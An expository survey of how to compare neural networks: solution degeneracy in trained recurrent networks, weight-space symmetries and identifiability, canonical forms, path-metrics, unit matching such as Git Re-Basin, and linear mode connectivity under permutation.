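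Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, trained 400 networks on each of three tasks. In one task, the network receives two pulses separated by a delay and must report which was larger. Some networks stored the first pulse by settling into a nearly constant state. Others cycled through a loop of states, with a different loop for each pulse size. Both kinds did well in training, but the output of a looping network began to oscillate when pulses were larger and delays longer than in training. Turner and colleagues condensed each network's dynamics into a small graph and found only a handful of types for each task.

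In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured the spread separately at several levels. They trained 3,400 networks, 50 for each condition, on four tasks: remembering the latest signal on several channels, comparing two pulses, generating sine waves and keeping track of a moving position. They stopped training at a fixed loss for each task, so that networks trained on the same task performed about equally well, and then took three measurements.

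- For behaviour, they doubled the length of the trials (or, in the pulse task, of the delay) and took the standard deviation of the networks' losses.
- For dynamics, they fitted a linear rule to each network that predicts its next hidden state from recent ones. The distance between two networks is the difference that remains between their rules after the best rotation.
- For weights, they reordered the units of one network to bring its recurrent weight matrix as close as possible to the other's, and took the Frobenius norm of the difference.

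They varied task difficulty, network size, the strength of feature learning and the strength of regularisation, meaning penalties that push the recurrent weights towards being sparse or low in rank. A network with weak feature learning relies mostly on its initial random features, whereas strong feature learning reshapes the network's weights and activations to suit the task.

| What increases | Variation in behaviour | Variation in dynamics | Variation in weights |
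|---|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty | falls | falls | rises |
| Feature learning | rises | falls | rises |
| Network size | falls | falls | falls |
| Regularisation | falls | falls | falls |

Harder tasks and stronger feature learning therefore make networks' dynamics more alike but their weights less alike. Huang and colleagues suggest this is probably because harder tasks leave fewer workable dynamics but force the weights to move further from their different random starting points. They found that the weights did change more on harder tasks. The same pattern appeared when they made the pulse task harder in other ways, by lengthening the delay or requiring the networks to report the size of the difference as well as its sign.

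The weight distance can be large even between networks that compute the same function. These networks use the tanh nonlinearity, so reversing the sign of a hidden unit and all its connections leaves the function unchanged. The distance corrects for reordering but not for these reversals. It also grows with the overall size of the weights. For networks of different sizes, Huang and colleagues divided the distance by the number of weights. If the typical difference per weight stays the same, the Frobenius norm grows only as the square root of that number, so the division alone would make larger networks look more alike.

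They also compared activations with SVCCA, and those scores did not follow the trends in dynamics. They attribute this to SVCCA treating the activations at each time step as separate samples, which ignores how one state leads to the next. SVCCA has a poor record at matching layers in other networks, so it is hard to tell how much of the mismatch comes from the measure itself. Either way, similar static representations are weak evidence that two recurrent networks work in the same way.

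### Whether training makes activations informative

One objection to the elephants and to network B is that training would never produce them. Weight decay, a common penalty on the squares of the weights, pushes a linear network towards the minimum weight norm. Gradient descent from small starting weights has a similar tendency without an explicit penalty, and noise in the weights favours the minimum representation norm. If real networks stay close to these minimum-norm solutions, their activations should reflect the task. Braun and colleagues regard their results as compatible with this view, but they describe the tendency as a bias of training that one has to justify in each case, not as a general principle.

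In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained 40 networks to keep a running total of one of two noisy signals, with a cue selecting which one. The networks had different seeds and scales of starting weights, but all 40 found the same kind of solution, which stores the total as a position along a line of nearly stable states. Each network's activations predicted the others' almost perfectly.

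In the linear case, if both networks are in the same minimum-norm region, different similarity tables on the same training inputs imply different functions, because networks in that region with the same function must have the same table. This condition excludes the false alarm between A and B, because B is in neither region.

The reverse inference, from hidden activations to function, still fails. Network A has the smallest possible weights for the function that returns its input, and network C has the smallest possible weights for the function that reverses it. Each belongs to the most restricted region of its own task, yet their hidden activations are identical. This is because the matrix M, which holds the output directions, does not appear in ONOᵀ, and the table for the minimum weight norm also omits those directions. Rotating or reflecting all the targets therefore changes the function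 but not the table. For example, a linear classifier trained with the labels "cat" and "dog" swapped throughout would have the same similarity table as one trained with the correct labels. Comparing the outputs would reveal the swap, but that evidence about function would not come from the hidden activations.

Even networks whose outputs match on the training inputs can differ on others. Solutions with minimum representation norm all have the same similarity table, but their responses are unconstrained in directions that the training inputs never covered. In Huang and colleagues' experiments with trained recurrent networks, stronger feature learning made the dynamics more alike but performance on longer trials more varied, perhaps because the networks overfitted the training trials. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier to identify a network's type from its activity on training trials,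 and it partly succeeded. Since the types respond differently to unfamiliar inputs, this activity gives some information about behaviour outside training, though not enough to infer the function.

The objection also depends on knowing which bias training had. In a second experiment, Qian and Pehlevan penalized each new network according to how well its activations could linearly predict those of an earlier one. The new networks solved the same tasks through oscillating activity instead of stable states. Qian and Pehlevan could not use CKA for the penalty, because a network could drive the score towards zero by keeping the old solution and adding large amounts of irrelevant activity, much like the unit that carried 10x₂.

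A network's mechanism can also depend on whether its weights or its activity is kept small. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, analysed a linear recurrent network that must reproduce a number after a delay. Keeping the weights small leads to a single pattern of activity that persists through the delay. Keeping the activity small leads to a long chain of patterns that amplifies the signal just before it must be output, which requires larger weights. The chain is also more sensitive to noise in the activity, so robustness conflicts with low activity, unlike in the feedforward case.

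In the low-activity networks, the directions with the most variance differed from those along which a small disturbance during the delay would most affect the output. Linear CKA gives the most weight to high-variance directions, so it could miss differences in the activity that most affects the output.

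## Why different weights can give the same function

Take a ReLU network with one input, two hidden units and no biases, whose input weights are (1, −1) and output weights are (2, −1). It computes

f(x) = 2 · ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

One unit is active for positive x and the other for negative x. The graph has slope 2 to the right of zero and slope 1 to the left.

As a single list, the parameters are (1, −1, 2, −1). Swapping the units gives (−1, 1, −1, 2) and leaves the outputs unchanged, but the cosine between the two lists is −6/7, or about −0.86. If we instead multiply the first unit's input weight by 4 and divide its output weight by 4, we get (4, −1, 0.5, −1), which also gives the same outputs and has a cosine of about 0.62 with the original. A network with parameters (1, −1, 2, −2) computes a different function, 2x, but its cosine with the original is about 0.96, the highest of the three.

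The distance between the two lists of weights is also unreliable, because rescaling can make it arbitrarily large without changing the function. With a factor of 400 instead of 4, the rescaled copy is about 399 away from the original. A sensible comparison of weights has to account for every change that leaves the function the same.

### The symmetries of each architecture

Reordering works in any hidden layer of identical units, because the next layer only adds up their contributions, but rescaling depends on the nonlinearity. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, derive both from one condition. Suppose we multiply a layer's weights and biases by an invertible matrix A, just before the nonlinearity σ. The next layer can undo the change if some matrix B satisfies

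σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z

because we can then multiply the next layer's weights by B⁻¹. The matrices A that have such a B form a group, which Godfrey and colleagues call the intertwiner group of σ. For ReLU, it consists of the products of a reordering and a positive rescaling of each unit, and nothing else. If there is no nonlinearity, it contains every invertible matrix, which is why the two-layer linear networks had so much freedom.

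The condition allows only linear maps, so it can miss a symmetry that also shifts a bias. For the logistic sigmoid, Godfrey and colleagues list only reorderings of units. But the sigmoid satisfies σ(z) = 1 − σ(−z), so negating a unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged if one also adds the old outgoing weights to the next layer's biases.

| Component | Change | Compensation |
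|---|---|---|
| Any layer of identical units | Reorder the units | Reorder the next layer's weights to match |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | Multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by c > 0 | Divide its outgoing weights by c |
| tanh | Reverse the signs of a unit's incoming weights and bias | Reverse the signs of its outgoing weights |
| Logistic sigmoid | The same as for tanh | The same, and add the old outgoing weights to the next biases |
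| Power zᵈ | Multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by c ≠ 0 | Divide its outgoing weights by cᵈ |
| No nonlinearity | Multiply the layer's weights and biases by an invertible A | Multiply the next layer's weights by A⁻¹ |
| Attention head, queries and keys | Replace W_Q by MW_Q, with M invertible | Replace W_K by (M⁻¹)ᵀW_K |
| Attention head, values and outputs | Replace W_V by NW_V, with N invertible | Replace W_O by W_O N⁻¹ |
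| Residual stream | Rotate everything that layers write to it | Rotate back wherever layers read from it |

The last three rows concern transformers. An attention head computes how much one token draws on another by taking the dot product of a query W_Q x from one and a key W_K y from the other, xᵀW_QᵀW_K y. This depends only on the product W_QᵀW_K, in which M cancels. The head then averages the values W_V y and multiplies the average by W_O. Averaging is linear, so N cancels too. An operation between the paired matrices can restrict which M and N leave the function unchanged. For example, many language models encode a token's position by rotating its queries and keys, and in those models M must commute with the rotations.

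The residual stream is the running sum that every transformer layer reads from and adds to. The same rotation must apply to the whole stream, which is a case of Godfrey and colleagues' general condition that layers joined by residual connections must all undergo the same transformation. The normalisation step before each layer adds further conditions. Dividing a vector by its length commutes with rotation, but multiplying each coordinate by its own learned factor does not, so one must first absorb those factors into the matrices that follow. Some models also subtract the average of the coordinates, which singles out one direction. The rotation must preserve that direction unless one first builds the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream.

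These symmetries explain much of the difference between training runs, but not all of it. Godfrey and colleagues trained pairs of small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different seeds and joined the early layers of one to the later layers of the other. When the connecting map could only reorder the channels and rescale them by positive factors, the joined networks lost less than 10 percentage points of accuracy at all but one layer, from about 91%. With an unrestricted linear map, they lost almost nothing. So the units of one network are not simply reordered and rescaled copies of the other's.

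### When these are the only symmetries

For tanh networks with one hidden layer, Héctor Sussmann settled the question in 1992. His theorem concerns irreducible networks, which meet three conditions:

1. No unit has incoming weights that are all zero.
2. No unit has outgoing weights that are all zero.
3. No two units have the same incoming weights and bias, even after reversing all the signs of one of them.

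If two irreducible networks compute the same function, they have the same number of hidden units, and some combination of reorderings and sign reversals turns one into the other. With n hidden units, there are 2ⁿ · n! such combinations, or about 3.7 billion for ten units.

Sussmann's proof covered networks with a single output. *Irreducible Shallow Tanh Neural Networks Are a Manifold* (Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues, 2026) gives an elementary proof for any number of outputs. If two networks compute the same function, subtracting one from the other gives a sum of tanh units that is zero everywhere. But tanh units whose incoming weights and biases differ by more than an overall sign are linearly independent, meaning that a weighted sum of them is zero everywhere only if all its weights are zero. Every unit of one network must therefore cancel against a unit of the other.

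For this to work, the two networks only need to match exactly throughout some open region of inputs, however small. Tanh is an analytic function, so two tanh networks that match in that region also match everywhere else. This isn't true of ReLU networks, and the unit that switched on only above x = 3 is a counterexample. The guarantee requires exact agreement on infinitely many inputs, so no finite test set can show that it applies.

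Charles Fefferman later proved a similar result for tanh networks with several layers. According to *Neural network identifiability for a family of sigmoidal nonlinearities* (2019), his proof relied on assumptions about the weights that he hoped others would replace with minimal ones. *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020) presents a complete answer for tanh.

For ReLU networks, proofs often use creases, the places where a unit switches on or off and the slope of the function changes. The crease of a first-layer unit is flat. A second-layer unit's crease bends where it crosses a first-layer crease, and the bend carries information about the weight between the two units. An earlier method recovers all the parameters, up to reordering and rescaling, when the creases of every pair of units in adjacent layers cross and some technical conditions hold. *Hidden Symmetries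 of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) builds on this method and proves that if every layer is at least as wide as the input, a set of parameter settings with positive volume has no symmetries other than reordering and rescaling.

Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, extended this to every architecture whose input and hidden layers all have at least two units. They show that each of these architectures has an open region of identifiable settings. The "most" in the title refers to architectures, and the result doesn't establish how much of the parameter space such regions fill. It does imply that, near a well-chosen setting, the number of independent ways the function can vary is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units, because each hidden unit can be rescaled without changing the function. The two-unit network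 is too small for the theorem but fits the same count. It has four parameters and two hidden units, which leaves two numbers, the slopes on either side of zero.

Experiments provide evidence that a network's function can determine its weights. In *Sequencing the Neurome*, Goldfeder, Roets and colleagues (2024) reconstructed hidden networks by choosing inputs and observing only the outputs. They knew the architecture and assumed standard initialisation and training. The largest network had 1.6 million parameters and took 5.5 million queries. After choosing the equivalent copy closest to the target, they found no parameter off by more than 0.0001. They reported the average error separately for each weight matrix because rescaling can lower an average taken over all the weights, by shrinking those in the larger matrix and enlarging those in the smaller one. The method sometimes failed when layers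 narrowed too quickly or too slowly, and had particular trouble with networks that narrow and then widen again.

### Redundant units and hidden symmetries

Reducible networks, which violate at least one of the three conditions for irreducibility, have many more equivalent parameter settings. For example, if two tanh units have identical incoming weights and biases and outgoing weights of 2 and 3, any other pair of outgoing weights that adds up to 5 gives the same function. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* proves that any two equivalent parameter settings of a reducible network are connected by a path of straight segments along which the function stays the same. If at least half the units are unnecessary, seven segments are enough.

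Reducible settings have zero volume in parameter space, so a randomly chosen network is almost never exactly reducible. Training does not choose at random, however, and may favour simple solutions that use fewer units than are available. A network can also be nearly reducible. Consider the tanh network

n · tanh(x + 1/n²) − n · tanh(x)

As n grows, the outgoing weights grow without limit, but the function shrinks towards zero. Networks with close functions therefore need not have close parameters. However, Bioli and colleagues proved that if a sequence of networks with the same number of units approaches an irreducible network in function, the parameters stay bounded and, up to symmetry, approach those of the irreducible network. Their theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it does not bound the difference in weights for a given difference in function.

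In deep ReLU networks, the exceptions form a set with positive volume. Grigsby and colleagues call the extra freedom a hidden symmetry and describe several ways it arises. One is a unit that never switches on. ReLU outputs are never negative, so a unit in a later layer is always off if its bias and all its incoming weights are negative. Slight changes to those weights don't affect the network's output.

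Another involves two units in adjacent layers that are never active together. Suppose the first layer contains ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and a second-layer unit computes

ReLU(ReLU(−x) + w · ReLU(x) − 1)

For negative x, the term with w is zero. For positive x, a negative w pushes the unit further below its threshold. So changing w from −1 to −1,000 doesn't change the function, even though no reordering or rescaling turns one version of the network into the other.

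Grigsby and colleagues studied how common hidden symmetries are in randomly initialised networks by estimating the number of independent ways a small change in the parameters can alter the function. Their estimates suggest that the chance of having no hidden symmetries falls towards zero as networks get deeper and rises towards one as the input and the layers get wider together. This trend may not hold for trained networks.

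For shallow tanh networks, removing the redundant units leaves only the standard symmetries. Grillo and Montúfar showed that this is not true of ReLU networks. They constructed an open set of parameter settings for which no smaller version of the network could compute the same function, yet the weights could still vary continuously without changing that function.

### Canonical forms

If reordering and rescaling are the only symmetries, we can remove them by choosing a canonical form, a single representative for all the equivalent settings. In the two-unit network, we can divide each unit's input weight by its absolute value, multiply its output weight by the same number, and then list the units in order of decreasing input weight.

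| Network | Parameters | After normalising | After sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, −1, 2, −1) | (1, −1, 2, −1) | (1, −1, 2, −1) |
| Units swapped | (−1, 1, −1, 2) | (−1, 1, −1, 2) | (1, −1, 2, −1) |
| First unit rescaled | (4, −1, 0.5, −1) | (1, −1, 2, −1) | (1, −1, 2, −1) |
| Different function | (1, −1, 2, −2) | (1, −1, 2, −2) | (1, −1, 2, −2) |

The three equivalent networks now have identical parameters, and the network with a different function still has different ones. When a unit has more inputs, one divides its incoming weights by the length of the vector they form. Weight decay has a similar effect during training. It would change the first unit's weights from 1 and 2 to √2 and √2, which have the same product and the smallest possible sum of squares. But it doesn't put the units in a standard order.

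The paper on reducible tanh networks gives an algorithm that also removes redundant units. It first merges duplicate units by adding their outgoing weights, moves the contribution of constant units into the output bias, and sets the leftover parameters to zero. It then reverses signs until every remaining incoming weight is positive, and sorts the units by incoming weight and bias. Two networks compute the same function exactly when the algorithm returns the same parameters for both. Rüger and Ossen's earlier procedure, published in 1997, only reversed signs and sorted. It would give different results for a pair of duplicate units with outgoing weights of 2 and 3 and a pair with 4 and 1, although both pairs compute the same function.

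Canonical forms work well for testing exact equivalence, but they can badly distort the distance between networks that are only nearly equivalent. Suppose we add biases to the two-unit network and sort its units by increasing bias. In one version the first unit's bias is 0.01, in another it is −0.01, and in both the second unit's bias is 0. The outputs of the two versions never differ by more than 0.04, and the cosine between their parameters is above 0.9999. After sorting, the units are in opposite orders, and the cosine is −0.86. In a layer with thousands of units, many biases are nearly tied, so a little more training could reorder many of the units.

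Sorting by a different quantity only changes which networks cause a jump, because every rule for ordering the units jumps somewhere if at least two numbers describe each unit. To see why, we can picture two units as points in a plane. Suppose both points rotate half a turn around their midpoint. They never collide, and they end up in each other's places. The pair is then the same as at the start, so the canonical form must list it in the same order. But a rule that never jumps would keep the same moving point first throughout, and so would list the final pair in the opposite order.

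*Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (2024) proves similar results for other groups. For n points in d ≥ 2 dimensions, no continuous canonical form exists under rotations when n ≥ d. The residual stream meets this condition because every column of every matrix that writes to it counts as a point, and there are far more columns than dimensions.

A notebook entry, *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), describes the ideal canonical form as one where weights that are close but not equivalent stay close. The half-turn argument shows that no such form exists for reorderings. Searching for the best reordering separately for each pair of networks avoids the jump, but it is much more work.

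### The chain normalization rule

One can also replace the weights with quantities that reordering does not affect. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Weight Similarity of Neural Networks via Chain Normalization Rule and Hypothesis-Training-Testing*, write each layer's weights as a matrix with one row per incoming value and one column per unit. Reordering the units of the first layer replaces W₁ by W₁Q, where Q is a permutation matrix. Since QQᵀ is the identity, W₁W₁ᵀ stays the same. For the first l layers, they use the product

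W₁W₂ ⋯ W_l W_lᵀ ⋯ W₂ᵀW₁ᵀ

which reordering leaves unchanged for the same reason. Each such chain is a square table with one row and one column per input coordinate. The inputs have a fixed order, so one can compare the tables of different networks directly.

They tested the rule by trying to tell from a network's weights what it had learned. They divided the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, into 50 tasks of four classes each, and trained 100 networks per task. They then used a linear classifier to identify the task of networks it had not seen, where guessing would be right 2% of the time. Using the chains, the classifier was right at least 99% of the time for both fully connected and convolutional networks. Using one layer's raw weights at a time, it was right 63% of the time for the first layer of the fully connected networks and less than 10% of the time for every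 other layer of either type.

Wang and colleagues' experiment shows that weights carry information about the training task and that the arbitrary order of the units hides most of it. They also concluded that training runs on the same task converge to similar solutions, but this goes further than their evidence, because a classifier can succeed if the weights share a few recognisable features and differ in everything else. For instance, W₁W₁ᵀ shows which pixels have similar first-layer weights, and this similarity may depend on the kinds of picture in the training set.

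The chains are a poor guide to function because they leave out the nonlinearity. The two-unit network has W₁W₁ᵀ = 2, and its second chain is (1·2 + (−1)·(−1))² = 9. A network with output weights (1, −2) has the same two chains, but its slopes on either side of zero are swapped. A network with output weights (−2, 1) also has the same chains, but it computes the negative of the original function. Rescaling can still change any chain except the last. For example, multiplying the first unit's input weight by 4 changes W₁W₁ᵀ from 2 to 17.

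### Path-metrics

For ReLU networks, a different set of products is unchanged by rescaling and also leads to a guarantee about the function. In *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) multiply the weights along every path through the network from an input to an output. Paths can also start at a bias. The list of these products is the path-lifting, Φ(θ). The two-unit network has two paths, with products 1 · 2 = 2 and (−1) · (−1) = 1, so Φ = (2, 1). The rescaled copy has the same list, since 4 · 0.5 = 2.

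The path-metric is the sum of the absolute differences between two such lists. Gonon and colleagues proved that if no weight or bias has opposite signs in the two networks, then for every input x

‖f(θ, x) − f(θ′, x)‖₁ ≤ max(‖x‖_∞, 1) · ‖Φ(θ) − Φ(θ′)‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values and ‖x‖_∞ is the largest absolute value among the inputs. If we reduce the first output weight from 2 to 1.5, the path-metric is 0.5. At x = 1 the outputs are 2 and 1.5, so the bound is exact there. Unlike a score on test data, the bound covers inputs that nobody has tried, although it loosens as the inputs get larger.

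The bound follows from how a ReLU network computes its output. For a given input, each path whose units are all on contributes the product of its weights times the input value where it starts, and the output is the sum of these contributions. If the same units are on in both networks, the differences between the two networks' products limit how far the outputs can differ. Otherwise, the proof uses a gradual change from one network to the other, along which the small changes in the products add up to no more than the total difference between them.

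The number of paths grows multiplicatively with depth, so a large network has too many to list. But the sum of the absolute products, ‖Φ(θ)‖₁, can be computed in one forward pass. The difference between the two networks' sums is at most the path-metric, and it equals the path-metric when no product is larger in size in the second network than in the first. Pruning a network (setting some of its weights to zero) or rounding its weights towards zero always meets this condition. For a ResNet18, which has about 12 million parameters, the calculation took 15 milliseconds.

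Gonon and colleagues used path products to decide which weights to prune from a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. After retraining, the network was as accurate as one pruned by the usual method, which removes the smallest weights. They then randomly rescaled the trained network's units, which does not change its function. After this rescaling, the usual method removed different weights and accuracy dropped sharply, while the path-based method removed the same weights as before.

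The path-metric does not account for reordering units. Swapping the two units turns (2, 1) into (1, 2), so the metric gives a distance of 2 between networks that compute the same function. A large path-metric therefore does not show that two networks compute different functions. The theory also excludes attention, so it does not apply to current language models.

The condition on signs is essential too. A network with input weights (−1, 1) and output weights (−2, 1) has the same path products as the original, (2, 1), but its slopes are 1 on the right and 2 on the left. The path-metric between the two networks is therefore zero, even though their functions differ. Pruning, rounding and small training steps usually preserve signs, so the bound is suited to comparing a network with a lightly edited copy. Two networks trained from different random starting points will almost certainly disagree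 on the sign of some weight. One can still get a bound by comparing each with an intermediate network in which every conflicting weight is zero, and adding the two distances. But if the signs are unrelated, about half the weights conflict, and setting them all to zero makes most of the path products in a deep network zero. The sum is then close to the total size of both lists of products, so the bound would be nearly the same for any two networks of that size.

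## Matching the units of two networks before comparing weights

We don't need a canonical form to compare just two networks. We can leave the first network as it is and search for the order of the second network's units that brings its weights closest to the first's.

### Matching as an optimisation problem

Let A_ℓ and B_ℓ be the weight matrices of layer ℓ in networks A and B, with one row per unit. If the permutation matrix P_ℓ reorders the units of B's layer ℓ, then B_ℓ becomes P_ℓB_ℓP_{ℓ−1}ᵀ, because its rows follow the units of layer ℓ and its columns follow those of the layer before. Weight matching looks for the permutations that minimise

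Σ_ℓ ‖A_ℓ − P_ℓB_ℓP_{ℓ−1}ᵀ‖²_F

with the inputs and outputs kept in their original order. Reordering does not change the sum of B's squared weights, so minimising this distance is the same as maximising the dot product of the two lists of weights.

Trying every order is impractical, since a network with three hidden layers of 512 units has about 10^3498 of them (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022, *Git Re-Basin*). With a single hidden layer, we can instead score each pair of units, one from A and one from B, by adding the dot product of their incoming weights to the dot product of their outgoing weights. We then match the units one-to-one so that the total score is as large as possible. This is a linear assignment problem, which fast algorithms solve exactly.

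With more hidden layers, the score for pairing two units depends on how we have paired the units in the neighbouring layers. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that the problem is then NP-hard, so nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in a reasonable time. Their own algorithm settles for an approximate answer:

1. Start with all of B's units in their original order.
2. Pick a hidden layer ℓ and hold the order of every other layer fixed. Compute the table A_ℓP_{ℓ−1}B_ℓᵀ + A_{ℓ+1}ᵀP_{ℓ+1}B_{ℓ+1}, whose entry in row i and column j is the score for pairing A's unit i with B's unit j.
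3. Solve the linear assignment problem for that table and reorder the layer accordingly.
4. Do the same for the other hidden layers, in random order, and repeat the whole round until nothing changes.

Every change increases the dot product, and the units can be ordered in only finitely many ways, so the algorithm must stop. It took 3 seconds for the network with 512-unit layers and 33 seconds for a ResNet50, a standard image classifier.

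An example from Ainsworth and colleagues, with numbers added here, shows why the rounds matter. Two networks have one input, two hidden layers of two units each, one output and no nonlinearity. The first-layer weights are (1, 1.1) in both. Network A has the middle matrix diag(1, 0.1) and output weights (1, 0), so it computes x. Network B has the middle matrix diag(0, 1) and output weights (0, 1), so it computes 1.1x. A method that goes through the layers once and compares only incoming weights leaves B's units where they are, and averaging the two networks' weights then gives a network that computes about 0.55x. The algorithm above also compares outgoing weights and eventually swaps the two units in each of B's hidden layers, after which the averaged network computes 1.05x.

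The algorithm can also stop too early. Suppose we change both middle matrices to the identity. With the units in their original order, the dot product between the networks is 4.21. Swapping the units in only the first hidden layer of B lowers it to 2.2, and swapping them in only the second lowers it to 3.21, so an algorithm that changes one layer at a time stops immediately. But swapping them in both layers would raise the dot product to 5.2 and cut the distance between the networks from 1.41 to 0.14.

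### Matching by activations and by optimal transport

An older approach pairs units that respond alike. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four networks of the same design on ImageNet from different random starting points. For two networks at a time, they computed the correlation between the activations of each unit in one network and each unit in the same layer of the other, over the validation images. They found the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation and compared it with a looser pairing in which several units of one network could share a partner in the other.

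In the first layer, the looser pairing produced correlations from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. Many units had an almost perfect counterpart, but some had no close one. Where the two pairings differed, the one-to-one pairing often gave a much lower correlation. Li and colleagues suggested that networks may devote different numbers of units to the same features. If one network has six units for faces and the other has five, one-to-one pairing must match the sixth with an almost unrelated unit.

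Ainsworth and colleagues tested a version that pairs units by minimising the squared distance between their activations. It can treat each layer separately, so it finds the exact minimum. But it needs inputs, and the pairing depends on which ones are used. If a unit stays off on all of them, its activations don't help identify its partner, though its weights might.

One-to-one pairing also works poorly when networks divide features differently. Optimal transport allows partial matches. In its simplest form, it replaces the permutation matrix with a table of fractions whose rows and columns each add up to 1, so a unit of A can correspond to, say, 60% of one unit of B and 40% of another. The method chooses the fractions that minimise the total distance between matched units, measured on weights or activations. Singh and Jaggi introduced this approach, called OT fusion, in 2020. But a table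 of fractions is generally not a symmetry, because mixing two units changes what the network computes. A small distance after soft matching may therefore partly reflect changes that the matching made to B.

OT fusion also goes through the layers only once. Ainsworth and colleagues compared it with their own algorithm, weight matching, on two ResNet50 networks trained on ImageNet. They averaged the matched weights and tested the resulting network, which had an accuracy of 1.4% with OT fusion and 51% with weight matching. When they limited weight matching to a single pass, accuracy fell to about 7%, so most of the gap seems to come from the repeated passes.

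### The loss barrier

Averaging is the usual test of a match. If L is the loss on some dataset, the loss barrier between two parameter settings is

B(θ, θ′) = max over 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1 of { L(λθ + (1 − λ)θ′) − [λL(θ) + (1 − λ)L(θ′)] }

The first term is the loss at a point on the straight line between the settings. The bracket is what the loss would be at that point if it changed evenly along the line. When the barrier is close to zero, the networks are linearly mode connected.

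Without matching, even a network and its reordered copy can have a high barrier between them. The two-unit ReLU network with parameters (1, −1, 2, −1) computes the same function as its swapped copy (−1, 1, −1, 2). Their midpoint, (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5), outputs zero for every input. The original network outputs 2 at x = 1 and −1 at x = −1. If these outputs are the targets, both networks have zero error, but the midpoint has a mean squared error of 2.5. Swapping the units back removes this barrier.

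Measuring the barrier requires data, even though weight matching does not. The loss is an average over chosen inputs, so the barrier changes with those inputs.

### The permutation conjecture

In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured that networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) likely have no loss barrier between them once their units are reordered to match. If so, the many solutions that SGD finds are reorderings of points in one large region of low loss.

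Entezari and colleagues had indirect evidence that reordering units could remove the barriers between separately trained networks. According to Ainsworth and colleagues, the evidence was that these barriers resembled those between randomly reordered copies of one network. Ainsworth and colleagues objected that the resemblance would also hold if every pair of solutions had a barrier between them, whatever the order of their units. Finding orders that remove the barrier is better evidence, and weight matching made that practical.

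The results from 2022 set the pattern for later work. Matching removed the barriers between fully connected networks trained on MNIST. For ResNet20 networks trained on CIFAR-10, it removed them only when each layer was 32 times its normal width. For ResNet50 networks of normal width trained on ImageNet, it reduced the barrier by 67%. Matching failed early in training, for some learning rates, and for ConvNeXt, a design with few permutation symmetries.

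Some of the barrier that remained after matching came from averaging the units rather than from bad matches. If two matched units have the same variance and a correlation of 0.4, their average has only 70% of that variance, and this reduction compounds over many layers. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues named this variance collapse and corrected it with REPAIR, a method that rescales the averaged network's units. REPAIR cut the remaining barrier by 74% for a ResNet50 on ImageNet and by 90% for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. But a rescaled network no longer lies on the straight line between the originals, so its low loss is not strictly evidence for the conjecture.

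*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the conjecture. In the weak form, some reordering of units connects each pair of networks, but network B may need one order to match A and another to match C. In the strong form, each network has a single order that connects it to all the others. Only the strong form would place all the networks in one valley.

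Theoretical results cover simpler networks. For linear networks with invertible weight matrices, *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that, up to permutation, all the best solutions are connected by paths along which the loss stays at its minimum. Solutions can fall into separate groups because no continuous path of invertible matrices leads from a positive determinant to a negative one, but swapping two units changes the determinant's sign. The paths need not be straight. In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu (2025) studied two-layer ReLU networks that learn to imitate another network, and found that the barrier falls, rises and then falls again as the networks get wider.

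Ainsworth and colleagues gave a counterexample for networks in general. The task is to recognise points in the square from −1 to 1 with x₁ < 0 and x₂ > 0. On every point of the square, both of their networks compute

−ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₂)

which is zero in the right quadrant and its edges, and negative elsewhere. Each network has two hidden layers of two units. Network A cuts off the irrelevant values of x₂ in its first hidden layer and those of x₁ in its second, and network B does so in the opposite order. If we average them in their given order, all the weights in the first two layers cancel and the result outputs −1 everywhere. The other three possible orders fail too.

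These networks were built by hand, so the example does not contradict a conjecture about SGD. But it shows that a barrier can remain between two networks that compute the same function on every relevant input, however their units are reordered.

### What weight matching brings together

Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, found that the two networks' weights stayed far apart after matching. This counts against the explanation that the barrier is low because matching makes the weights nearly equal, a version of which *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) gave. Ito, Yamada and Kumagai also compared weight matching with a direct search, which uses training data to find the permutation that gives the averaged network the lowest loss.

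| Network and dataset | Distance before | Distance after weight matching | Barrier | Distance after direct search | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 799.5 | 746.5 | 0.035 | 799.8 | 0.060 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 710.8 | 661.1 | 0.167 | 711.1 | 0.119 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 121.9 | 100.0 | −0.183 | 118.3 | −0.342 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 81.2 | 64.8 | −0.033 | 74.0 | −0.037 |

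The barriers are measured at the midpoint, and a negative value means that the averaged network did better than the originals. Weight matching reduced the distance by only 7% to 20%. If the two lists of weights start out perpendicular and equal in length, reductions of 7% and 20% correspond to cosines between them of about 0.13 and 0.36 after matching.

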